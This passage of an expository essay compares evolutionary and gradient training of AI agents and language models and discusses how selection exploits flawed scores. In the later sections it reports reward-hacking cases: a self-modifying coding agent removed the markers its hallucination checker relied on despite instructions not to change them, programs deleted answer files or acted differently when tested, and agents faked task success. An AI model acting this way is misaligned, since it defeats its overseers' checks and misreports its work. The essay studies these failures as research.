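The population of 32 adapters is meant to prevent preference collapse, in which training settles on a narrow style of answer that satisfies the training objective but neglects what some users prefer. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves while the original weights stay fixed. It represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, thin tables of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 leave about 131,000 numbers to evolve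 instead of 16.8 million.

Each adapter receives separate scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. One adapter *dominates* another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. The adapters that no other adapter dominates form the Pareto set. Selection favours adapters in this set and, among equals, those with few close neighbours. A grid like the one in MAP-Elites also stores adapters with different combinations of the three scores.

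A Pareto set is useful when priorities change because no choice of weights can make a dominated adapter better than the one that dominates it. Guo and colleagues found some adapters with scores of about 0.85 for helpfulness and 0.76 for harmlessness, and others with about 0.72 and 0.95. If a company cares only about those two scores and gives helpfulness 80 per cent of the weight, the first kind scores 0.83 overall and the second 0.77. If helpfulness has 30 per cent, the first scores 0.79 and the second 0.88. The two kinds score equally when helpfulness has about 59 per cent of the weight, and the company can switch between them without retraining.

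Guo and colleagues gave every method 48 hours of GPU computing and repeated each run 30 times. They divided prompts into 50 groups and counted a group as covered if accuracy on it was above 60 per cent. Their method covered 82.5 per cent of the groups, compared with 70.0 per cent for ORPO, the best gradient-based method. The share of prompts with nearly formulaic answers fell from 20.6 to 11.0 per cent. On a general test of preferences, the two methods were almost equal, at 75.5 and 75.0 per cent.

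The population alone didn't produce this result. Without the rule that favours adapters with few neighbours, coverage fell to 70.0 per cent, the same as for ORPO. Without the grid, it fell to 71.2 per cent. This fits the arithmetic of takeover, which implies that a population will behave much like a single model unless something protects its variety.

The experiment used one model with 7 billion parameters and relied on automatic scores instead of human judgement. Each gradient method produced only one model. A natural alternative would be to train a few models by gradient steps, each with different priorities, and blend their weights. Guo and colleagues discuss this approach but didn't include it in the comparison.

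The advantage of a Pareto set also disappears if the new objective includes something nobody scored. For example, a company might decide that answers must be short. An adapter that gives short answers but is slightly worse on all three original scores would be dominated, so selection would have favoured others. The set helps a company change the balance between helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, but not add a fourth aim.

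### Who decides what counts as different

Every method that protects variety depends on a measure of difference that somebody has to choose. In the cleaning-robot grid, a quiet copy that scored 11 replaced A, which scored 9. Suppose the copy cleaned 13 square metres and had one collision, while A cleaned 9 and had none. When the robots move into the room full of glass, and the penalty for a collision rises from two points to six, the copy scores 7 and A would have scored 9. A was lost because the grid protected quiet robots but not careful ones. If the designer had counted collisions as a feature, A would still be in the grid.

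Cully and colleagues found that the choice of features mattered little for their walking robot. It recovered about as well when they picked six features at random from a list of 63. But all 63 described how the robot moved, and the task was still to walk.

Feiden, Paparella and Garcke (2024), in *Generalizing Diversity with the Signature Transform*, found a much larger effect. They evolved two populations to balance a pole on a cart. In the first, they compared agents by a hand-picked measure, where the cart and pole were at the end of a trial. In the second, they condensed each agent's whole movement over time into 155 numbers, without deciding in advance which parts mattered.

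They then changed gravity and the length of the pole to make 400 versions of the task. For each version, they took the highest score any agent in the population achieved, then added these up to get a robustness score. This measures coverage directly, but it assumes that someone can always pick the right agent. The table gives the average per version, out of 500 points. An agent contributes if it is needed to reach the population's best results.

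| Population | Agents | Agents that contribute | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied by final position | 612 | 34 | 147 |
| Varied by whole movement | 127 | 20 | 256 |
| Ordinary trained agents | 48 | 16 | 254 |

The 612 agents had learned to finish in many different places, but this helped little when gravity changed. The second population did much better with about a fifth as many agents, so the kind of variety measured by the general measure was more useful.

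In the last row, Feiden and colleagues trained those 48 agents separately with four standard methods, 12 per method, and did nothing to make them different. Together the agents were as robust as the best evolved population, which weakens the case for quality diversity. The comparison doesn't equalise the training, and the researchers call their examples anecdotal. Still, anyone who proposes to evolve a reserve should first check whether a few dozen ordinary agents would do as well.

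Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the best agents in a MAP-Elites grid tend to have similar parameters even when they behave very differently. This makes the search easier, because a good agent of one kind is a good starting point for finding another. But agents with similar parameters may also share a weakness that none of the features chosen to define the grid reveals.

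### When a reserve repays its cost

Suppose a reserve costs B to build, and adapting to each new objective costs a with the reserve and s without it. The reserve repays its cost after

n = B / (s − a)

new objectives. In the card game, B was at least 300,000 episodes and s − a was about 10,000, which gave 30.

The formula works only if all the trials use the same resources and carry the same risk. For the walking robot, the 40 million trials counted in B took place in a simulator, while the eight trials after the injury took place on a real robot, where each fall might cause more damage. Two weeks of computing is worthwhile for a robot that nobody can reach to repair, and one map serves every later injury and every robot of the same design. For agents that can learn only in the real world, 40 million trials would be infeasible.

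Each extra feature multiplies the number of cells a grid has to fill. With five values per feature, six features give 15,625 cells and ten give nearly 10 million. Designers can instead fix the number of cells, as Feiden and colleagues did when they divided a 155-dimensional space into 625 regions, but each region then covers a wide range of behaviour and keeps only one agent.

Designers can also replace some trials with predictions. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) describes a method that learns from past trials to estimate how well new candidates will score. But if the objective changes, predictions of the old score are no longer enough, and designers need to test at least some of the stored agents again.

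A reserve is therefore worth building when simulated trials take little compute, failures in use do a lot of damage, and the designers expect many changes along features they can already name. A company that expects to replace its objective once, in a direction it can't foresee, would usually do better to wait and train a new agent, unless the old agent could do serious harm before the new one is ready. Even then, a small set of separately trained agents may be enough.

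## Whether evolutionary search produces sturdier models than gradient training

A designer who decides against a reserve may still use evolution to train a single model. Some researchers expect the result to be sturdier than a model trained by gradient steps. Their argument concerns evolution strategies, which move a model towards whichever of its noisy copies score well. Under this method, a model gains nothing from its own good score unless its noisy copies also score well.

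### Why averaging favours broad peaks

Suppose a model has one parameter, and its score has two peaks, one sharp and one broad. At a distance x from the top, a model scores 1 − 5x² on the sharp peak and 0.9 − 0.5x² on the broad one. If noise with standard deviation σ scatters many copies around a peak, x² averages σ², so the copies average 1 − 5σ² around the sharp peak and 0.9 − 0.5σ² around the broad one.

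| σ | Average around the sharp peak | Average around the broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.988 | 0.899 |
| 0.15 | 0.888 | 0.889 |
| 0.30 | 0.550 | 0.855 |

The two averages are equal when 4.5σ² = 0.1, or σ is about 0.15. With more noise, evolution strategies favour the broad peak, although the model at its centre scores only 0.9. The losses add up over parameters, so with 100 parameters like this one, the averages are equal at a σ of only 0.015.

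Something similar can happen to anything that reproduces with errors. Suppose one kind of self-copying program makes three copies per generation and another makes two, but mutations ruin 10 per cent of the first kind's copies and 2 per cent of the second's. The first kind grows faster, with 2.7 working copies against 1.96. At ten times the mutation rate, the losses rise to about 65 and 18 per cent, and the second kind grows faster, with 1.63 working copies against 1.05. Claus Wilke and colleagues reported this effect in digital organisms in 2001 and called it "survival of the flattest".

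### A walking robot with altered weights

An early test on neural networks came from Uber's AI laboratory. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained networks of about 167,000 parameters to make a simulated humanoid robot walk. They compared evolution strategies with a genetic algorithm and with TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method. They took ten models from each method that scored about 6,000 and made 1,000 randomly altered versions of each model. They then divided the median score of those versions by the original model's score.

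The models from evolution strategies kept significantly more of their performance than the others, partly because the test used the same amount of noise as their training. The genetic algorithm needed noise about a ninth as large in training because bigger mutations ruined too many offspring.

But the genetic algorithm produced the least sturdy models. They did worse than the gradient-trained ones even when Lehman and colleagues tested them with the smaller noise used during their evolution. In the one-parameter example, the penalty on a sharp peak grows with σ², so noise a ninth as large creates only about an eightieth of the pressure towards broad peaks. The sturdiness therefore seems to come from averaging over large perturbations rather than from evolution in general. Lehman and colleagues suggest that designers could build the same pressure into gradient training.

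Averaging scores over noisy copies of a model can also lead the search to a bad result. In one artificial landscape, the score rises towards a central point but drops to zero in a small hole around it. With wide noise, evolution strategies placed the model in the hole, because most of its copies landed in the high-scoring area around it. Deployed without the noise, the model would score zero.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that, as the number of copies grows, the updates from evolution strategies approach those of a finite-difference method, which estimates a slope by changing the parameters and measuring how the score changes. The result seems to contradict the points above, but the finite differences in the proof use the same random perturbations as evolution strategies. If those perturbations are large, both methods measure the slope of the averaged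 score. The difference from ordinary gradient training disappears only when σ is very small.

### Thirty copies of a language model

Until recently, few people thought evolution strategies could train a large language model. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies to train networks with at most a few million parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters using only 30 copies per update.

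A toy version with one parameter and four copies shows how an update works. The parameter is 0.50 and σ is 0.1.

| Noise ε | Altered parameter | Reward | Standardised reward Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 8 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 7 | 0.63 |
| −0.5 | 0.45 | 5 | −0.63 |
| −1.0 | 0.40 | 4 | −1.26 |

The standardised reward, Z, is the reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. The program multiplies each Z by its noise, ε, and averages the results, which gives 0.79. It multiplies this by a step size of 0.05 and adds the result to the parameter, which becomes 0.54. In a language model, it does the same for billions of parameters at once. It can regenerate the noise from the random seed instead of storing it. It also skips the backward pass that gradient training needs, which saves a lot of memory.

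Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the method with two reinforcement learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how much each update can change the model's behaviour. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to the same question, then makes the above-average ones more likely.

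Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better of two GRPO settings. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, went from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent, while neither reinforcement learning method got it above 0.5. The total number of training answers scored was the same for each method. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every evolution run but tuned them for each reinforcement learning run.

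They also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking. Their evidence is an experiment in which they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of a reference answer. When there was little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with evolution strategies earned similar rewards without the penalty and did not produce nonsense. Results from evolution strategies also varied less between runs.

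Qiu and colleagues suggest that a cheating solution usually sits on a sharp peak, surrounded by poor solutions, so averaging over neighbouring models hides it. They say this explanation still needs direct evidence. It is plausible for a cheat that needs precise parameters, but a cheat that all the neighbouring models can also perform would sit on a broad peak. The experiment also used only two training questions and eight test questions. For one of the training questions, "3 + 5 =", the reward would rate "7" as highly as "8".

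### How well the rival was trained

Other researchers soon got different results. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu and colleagues' code for evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO. Both teams tested two of the same models on Countdown, with 200 training puzzles. The table shows percentage accuracy. For Qiu and colleagues' GRPO, it gives the better of their two settings.

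| Model | Method | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Evolution strategies | 37.3 | 53.0 |
| | GRPO | 14.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Evolution strategies | 16.8 | 15.2 |
| | GRPO | 14.5 | 37.6 |

For the Llama model, the two teams report similar results for evolution strategies, but GRPO scored more than twice as high in Abdi and colleagues' experiments as in Qiu and colleagues'. Abdi and colleagues report the highest accuracy reached during training, while Qiu and colleagues tested after a fixed amount of training, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Much of the original advantage of evolution strategies over GRPO probably came from weak GRPO runs.

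Abdi and colleagues report that evolution strategies scored within 3 to 4 points of GRPO. That is roughly true for seven of their eight combinations of model and task, but the gap for Llama on Countdown was 22 points. By March 2026, Cognizant, where Qiu works, was describing the method as performing "competitively" with PPO and GRPO on mathematical reasoning in its post *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026).

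### How far the model moves

Abdi and colleagues found that training a model with evolution strategies made it worse at an older skill, though one might expect such skills to survive if the method finds broad peaks. While the Qwen model learned Countdown, they tested it on HellaSwag, a set of questions about which ending best fits a short description. Its Countdown score levelled off after about 200 updates, but its HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10 per cent below its best. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed steady. Evolution strategies also moved the parameters about a thousand times as far from their original values as GRPO did, and Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to this.

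Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain why the model moves so far. Most directions in a language model's parameter space have almost no effect on the reward. In those directions, the noise from 30 copies doesn't average out, and nothing pulls the model back. It wanders at random, and after T updates its expected squared distance from the start is

α²Td/N

where α is the step size, d the number of parameters and N the number of copies. In their main experiment, α was 0.00075, d about 4 billion and N 30. After 100 updates, this gives a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of about 87. They measured 87.3. After 400 updates the formula gives 173, and they measured 173.0. GRPO had moved the model by 1.0 and 1.8.

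Hoy and colleagues calculate that very little of this movement improves the reward. If the reward changes linearly near the model, less than a hundred-millionth of an update's squared length lies along the direction that improves the reward fastest. The models still learned about as well as they did under GRPO. When the researchers blended the parameters of the two finished models in different proportions, accuracy never dropped sharply, so the two methods had reached different parts of the same broad region of similar accuracy.

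This plateau is largely a property of the original language model. A model that drifts far across it hasn't necessarily become sturdier, and may eventually reach an edge. In the one-parameter example, the loss of old skill grows with the square of the distance moved, so a model that moves 90 times as far needs a peak 8,100 times flatter to lose no more.

Hoy and colleagues trained one model on four tasks in turn: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. Evolution strategies clearly damaged the earlier skills with 300 updates per task, and still did so, but much less, with 100. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent under evolution strategies but rose to 78.3 under GRPO. On an instruction-following test, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

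Even 100 updates can be too many for another model. When Hoy and colleagues repeated the sequence once with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, evolution strategies raised its Countdown accuracy from 2 to 37 per cent, but it had fallen to 20 per cent by the end of the fourth task. Under GRPO, the model's accuracy was 38 per cent after the first task and 40 per cent after the last.

### Later tests of forgetting

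Qiu's laboratory replied in May 2026 with *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026). The laboratory's summary, *Preventing Forgetting in LLM Training with Evolution Strategies*, describes the forgetting as drift, because performance on earlier tasks often recovers as training continues, and adds that reinforcement learning can cause the same problem. However, a designer who stops training before performance recovers still gets the damaged model.

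In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found little forgetting, even though their models moved more than 40 times as far as under GRPO. They could restore most of the changed parameters to their original values without losing much of what the model had learned. They think Abdi and colleagues' model overfitted its 200 training puzzles. That is possible, but Hoy and colleagues also trained on 200 examples per task and found that the damage depended on the number of updates. Neither team varied the size of the training set while holding the number of updates constant, which would separate the two explanations.

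Ba and colleagues trained three models on school mathematics problems, then tested them on those and five other tasks. They counted how often a model's single answer was right, and how often at least one of 32 answers was right. The table shows the change from the original model, in percentage points averaged over the six tasks.

| Model | One answer, GRPO | One answer, evolution strategies | 32 answers, GRPO | 32 answers, evolution strategies |
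|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +1.9 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +3.0 | +1.8 | −1.6 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.9 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.1 |

GRPO improved the models' usual answer but narrowed the range of answers they gave. Suppose, for illustration, that one model always solves nine problems in ten and never solves the tenth, while another has an 80 per cent chance of solving any problem on each try. The first does better with one try, but with three tries the second solves about 99 per cent of the problems and the first still solves 90 per cent.

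*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), also from Qiu's laboratory, reports the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one comparison on three sets of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with evolution strategies lost the ability to solve 24 problems and gained the ability to solve 84 others. A published version of the model, which another team had trained with reinforcement learning, lost 106 and gained 52. When Hayes and colleagues took the most common of many answers, which doesn't require checking each one, evolution strategies also overtook reinforcement learning as the number of answers grew.

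This is the best evidence so far that evolution strategies preserve something useful for later, because a model that can still solve a problem in several ways gives designers more to select from if they change the objective. But the answers in these tests only had to be correct, and nobody checked whether the wider range included answers that would suit a different standard.

Keeping old abilities is less desirable when designers are correcting a wrong goal, because what the model keeps includes the behaviour they are trying to remove.

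### Tolerating noise and accepting a new goal

Evolution strategies end with one model, so designers have no other member of the population to switch to if the objective changes. Any protection beyond what another single model would offer must come from the averaging.

That sturdiness is a tolerance of changes to a model's parameters. Lehman and colleagues point out that it would help if a company rounded the parameters to make the model cheaper to run, but they leave open whether it also helps a model cope with noise in its surroundings or with new opponents. A changed goal is even less like a change to the parameters, because the parameters stay the same while the behaviour they produce is no longer what anyone wants.

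The same tolerance can even make a lineage slower to adapt. Suppose an agent's output is k times its only parameter, and its error is the squared distance between its output and the correct one. A mutation that changes the parameter by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1k, which gives an agent that was exactly right an error of 0.01k². If a new goal raises the correct output by 1, the lineage needs 10/k such mutations, all in the right direction. A smaller k therefore reduces the harm from each mutation but increases the number needed to adapt.

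Increasing k from 0.5 to 5 reduces the number of mutations needed to reach the new goal from 20 to two, but raises the error each mutation causes from 0.0025 to 0.25.

Parter and colleagues found this trade-off in their evolved lineages. Lineages that had always faced the same goal were more robust to mutation than those that had faced changing goals, but they adapted more slowly to a new goal. Choosing lineages by mutational robustness alone would therefore have favored the ones slower to adapt when the objective changed.

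A varied population can ease this conflict, but evolution strategies don't keep one from one update to the next.

Hoy and colleagues' sequence of four tasks comes closest to a test of adaptation in language models. In three runs with their main model, chemistry accuracy rose from 64 to 69 per cent under evolution strategies before chemistry training began, while under GRPO it stayed close to its starting level. This is promising, but each new task only added a skill and didn't make the old answers wrong.

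Researchers could make Qiu and colleagues' experiment on short answers a harder test by training one model with evolution strategies and another with GRPO until both were equally brief and accurate, then rewarding full explanations instead. They would have to retrain both models with the same method to separate the effect of the first training from that of the second. They could then compare how many updates each model needed to change its habits. Fewer updates for the model from evolution strategies would mean that its sturdiness had helped it adapt to the changed goal, while more would mean that the broad peak had slowed it.

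## Whether selection follows the designers' aim or a stand-in for it

When designers replace an objective, they also have to write a new score, which they use to pick an agent from the reserve, rank the mutants and guide any retraining. Nobody has yet used this score to select agents, so the designers don't know what unintended behaviour might also earn points. Selection will favour whatever scores well, including reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

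### Falling over instead of walking

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 cases of unexpected results from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. In one of the best known, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved bodies made of blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved them. He hoped for creatures that walked or slithered, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The population instead evolved into tall, rigid towers that covered ground quickly by falling over, and some somersaulted to keep going. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

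Peter Krcah, who bred creatures to jump, also had to change how he scored them. He first measured how high a creature's centre of gravity rose, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that stood still. He then measured how far the block that started lowest got from the ground, and some creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off and toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air and improved their scores nearly tenfold.

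The program GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software, and its fitness score is the number of tests a repaired program passes. In one experiment, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and every program then received a perfect score. A population usually shares one evaluator, so a single member can make every member's score meaningless.

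Lehman and colleagues chose these cases from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often such surprises occur. But they think the most common surprise in the field is probably selecting for something other than what the researcher intended.

### How a cheat spreads

More recent work measures how far a cheat can spread through a population. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 runs in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the best programs so far. One task was to schedule 300 transactions, and the top program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same cheat, and more than a third of all candidates got the cheat's score.

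Given equal compute, the leading evolutionary method's best program seemed to do 5.06 times as well on this task as the best of many programs that the model wrote independently. Among programs that scheduled every transaction, the ratio was 1.02.

A longer search is more likely to find a cheat. Suppose one new candidate in 1,000 contains a cheat that outscores every honest solution. The chance of finding at least one is about 10 per cent after 100 candidates, 63 per cent after 1,000 and almost 100 per cent after 10,000. Selection then copies the cheat into later candidates.

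A better search method can find cheats that weaker ones miss. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learned the dungeon game NetHack by reinforcement learning, with extra rewards based on a language model's assessment of progress. Its task was to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down, and its recorded success rate was an unprecedented 40 per cent. The agent achieved this by staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters change their appearance at random. Eventually a monster beside it looked like the Oracle, and the program recorded a success. Agents trained with earlier methods had not found this trick.

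The Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive of self-modifying coding agents over which Boudry and Müller's team disagree, produced a cheat that disabled its own detector. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) wanted to fix a fault in the language model behind the agents. When given very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running the command. It might report that a program had passed tests that were never run.

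To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the agents' code add markers to the log whenever the model used a tool. A checking function then searched the text the model wrote for those markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a call. An agent could score up to 2 points, averaged over three coding tasks.

One agent reached 1.67 honestly, after its lineage had tried, among other changes, removing invented tool calls from the output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers that the checker relied on from the logging code, although it had been instructed not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the checker could no longer detect them. Selecting parents by score alone will favor the second agent over the first.

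Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents while the agents modified themselves. Hiding them made cheating less frequent but did not eliminate it.

### Faster progress towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao use their model of adaptation to work out how a faulty evaluator affects a whole population. As before, the best share of agents taking the first action has changed from 0.4 to p = 0.6. One agent in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already behaves correctly, while the rest start at 0.4 and improve by search and learning. But the evaluator now directs them to a different value, p̃.

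Their Theorem 5 has three parts. First, measured against p̃, the agents improve exactly as fast as they would with a correct evaluator, so the evaluator's scores would show excellent progress. Trying more variants speeds up this improvement. With the settings of the earlier example, covering 99 per cent of the distance takes about 12 generations with one variant per generation and about 7 with ten.

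Second, the agents' growth regret, measured against the true best value, settles at R, which the earlier formula gives for f = p̃. R is positive whenever p̃ differs from p. Adding variants makes the regret reach R sooner but does not lower R.

In the third part, the evaluator guides search and learning, but the number of copies each agent leaves still depends on the true environment. The small lineage that behaves correctly therefore outgrows the others, and the population's overall regret eventually shrinks towards zero at a rate of 2R per generation. The table shows roughly how long the correct lineage takes to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population.

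| Evaluator's target (true best is 0.6) | Growth lost per generation, R | Generations to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 450 |
| 0.58 | 0.0008 | 11,000 |

A badly wrong evaluator soon becomes apparent because the agents that follow it leave far fewer copies. Selection hardly acts against a slightly wrong one, because it reduces growth so little. If the agents had stayed at 0.4 with no evaluator, the correct lineage would have needed about 114 generations to take over. An evaluator that moves them halfway, to 0.5, makes them better off but roughly quadruples that time. An error that barely affects growth can still matter in other ways. For example, a robot that breaks one vase a year may leave almost as many copies as a careful one.

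This correction works only if some agents have kept the right behaviour and reproduction depends on true outcomes. A varied reserve might meet the first requirement. An ordinary breeding program doesn't meet the second, because it chooses which agents to copy using the same score that guides improvement. In Lo and Zhao's example, a program that copied the agents closest to p̃ would delete the correct lineage.

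### Where a second signal could come from

Designers who breed agents therefore need other evidence of how well the agents are doing, with different errors from the score's. For cleaning robots, it might be a count of breakages or complaints. Such evidence arrives late, sometimes after the damage is done, but the robots have less opportunity to game it. Sales are a weaker check because customers may also buy agents that only look useful.

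Repeating the original measurement isn't enough to detect false scores. For the transaction task, Oved and colleagues reran the programs and counted how many transactions each one scheduled. In another task, programs planned how to send data across a network as cheaply as possible. The simulator calculated the cost from network data that the programs themselves had submitted, so some plans appeared far cheaper than they would really have been. Rerunning those programs produced the same false cost, and the researchers caught them only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

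A simple count can sometimes show that a program has ignored a limit its designers set. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), evolved programs had to choose which parts of a language model's working memory to keep within a fixed budget. Two kept everything. The evaluator had not checked how many items they returned, so the researchers added that check, corrected the programs and retested them.

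A separate test can also fail if agents behave differently in it. Charles Ofria wanted to prevent self-copying programs from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured each mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. The programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs, which were always the same.

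Ofria then gave the test the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment. The programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test by chance and copied themselves faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking how fast each lineage reproduced in the normal environment, so the programs were always being inspected and could no longer behave differently during a test.

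### What selected agents come to pursue

Even a correct score doesn't show what an agent will do in new conditions, because selection acts only on behaviour during training, and agents with quite different goals may behave alike there. For example, the agent that seemed to be collecting coins went on through the level without them.

AI safety researchers often illustrate this gap with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people whose genes spread, yet many people use contraception. On this account, our ancestors evolved desires, such as the desire for sex, that usually led to children at the time. Conditions have since changed, and the same desires now lead to fewer children. An agent might similarly learn a goal that earns a high score in training but leads to different behaviour afterwards. Nate Soares uses the phrase "sharp left turn" for a moment when an AI's abilities carry over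 to new situations but its good behaviour does not.

Some critics reply that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and was never a target. If a breeder copies three-quarters of the quiet robots and half of the loud ones, the quiet robots have 1.5 times the fitness, but the breeder is selecting for quietness. In nature, the favoured trait keeps changing. Dark moths did better on sooty trees, and pale ones did better again when the air cleared. On this view, people evolved a mixture of desires, including the desires to have children and care for them, and most people still have them. An agent selected consistently for one trait might keep it even more reliably.

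Defenders of the analogy answer that each of the moths' colours spread because it helped them survive and reproduce, so reproduction explains the whole sequence better than either colour does. They also agree that people have kept their old desires, since their argument depends only on those desires now having different results.

The critics' reply therefore works better against the strong claim that a trained agent's behaviour will depart far from what its designers selected. It does little to refute the weaker claim that an agent's goal and the score can diverge under new conditions, and that is enough to concern anyone who expects conditions to change.

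The essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* judges evolution by its results instead. It estimates that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. If intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that died out, but we don't. Some people also consciously want many descendants, and any genes behind that wish would spread if other drives failed.

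Commenters on the essay objected that selection favours genes that increase their share of a population, regardless of the population's size. Suppose a gene helps its carriers have slightly more children than their neighbours but makes everyone less fertile. It can spread until the species dies out, while a gene with the opposite effects can disappear. So a large population doesn't show that people pursue what selection favoured. One commenter added that the people with the most choice over family size tend to have fewer children. Another replied that groups with more children would replace them, so selection would correct the error.

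That may be true, but it is the same slow correction as in the third part of Theorem 5, which over many generations replaces individuals who pursue something else. A designer with agents already at work in an office needs those agents, rather than their distant successors, to behave well.

Controlled experiments are better evidence than a single evolutionary history. Lehman and colleagues describe one by Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, in which simulated agents had to learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison, because the researchers reassigned the objects in every generation. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, and the networks reversed their response after each reward. They would have failed as soon as two poisonous objects came in a row.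 Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

### When the whole population shares the mistake

A varied population offers no protection if every member has learned the same stand-in goal. Among 1,000 foragers bred under those conditions, some could be fast, some slow, and some could hug the walls, yet all of them might rely on the alternation. In that case, every agent would eat poison when the order changed, even though together they filled a quality diversity grid.

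If every agent has the same goal, selection can't correct it, even with a perfect new score, because the covariance between goal and fitness in the Price equation is zero. A mutation has to produce a different goal first.

Shared ancestry makes it more likely that every agent in a population pursues the stand-in. Suppose training leads nine agents in ten to learn it. If ten agents learn separately, the chance that all of them learn it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If they descend from one trained ancestor and inherit its goal, the chance is 90 per cent. Even if one agent has the right goal, it is useful only if somebody can identify it, and in training it looks like all the others.

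The designers therefore need to train the agents in situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour, such as two poisonous objects in a row, so that selection starts to favour the agents with the right goal. They can only do this deliberately if they suspect the link, although randomising everything they can will break some links that nobody noticed.

### Checking the score

In interactive evolution, people choose the parents themselves. Lehman suggests it as a safeguard because people have background knowledge that nobody has written into a score. Marc Schoenauer, for example, evolved maps of underground rock to match the echoes of controlled explosions. The maps scored very well on a standard criterion, but an expert saw at once that they showed chaotic piles of rock no experienced geologist would accept.

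Judging agents by hand is tedious. A run with 100 agents and 400 generations needs 40,000 judgements, which would take 333 hours at 30 seconds each. Lehman discusses sharing the work among many people or training a model to predict their choices, but agents could then evolve to exploit the model's predictions. A hurried human judge can also be fooled, for instance by a cleaning robot that hides the mess under a rug.

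Dharna and colleagues recount a real case in which people watched pairs of video clips of a robot hand and picked the clip where the hand seemed closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Held-out tests, which play no part in selection, take less human time. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues evolved agents on one set of coding problems and tested them on another. Evolving agents on SWE-bench raised their score on Polyglot from 14.2 to 28.9 per cent, almost as high as the 30.7 per cent reached by agents evolved on Polyglot itself. Evolving agents on Polyglot raised their SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent, compared with 50.0 per cent for agents evolved on SWE-bench. The smaller gain shows how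 much a single score can overstate general improvement, though it isn't evidence of cheating, since the two sets need different skills. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) similarly reports that programs evolved with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to rewrite code, improved less on test measures than expected.

A held-out test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If designers discard every population that fails it and breed another, they are selecting on the test, and after enough attempts a population will pass by exploiting the test's flaws. Passing also isn't evidence that a population meets the designers' aim if the test measures the wrong thing in the same way as the score. For example, Sims's towers would have passed a second speed test on flat ground.

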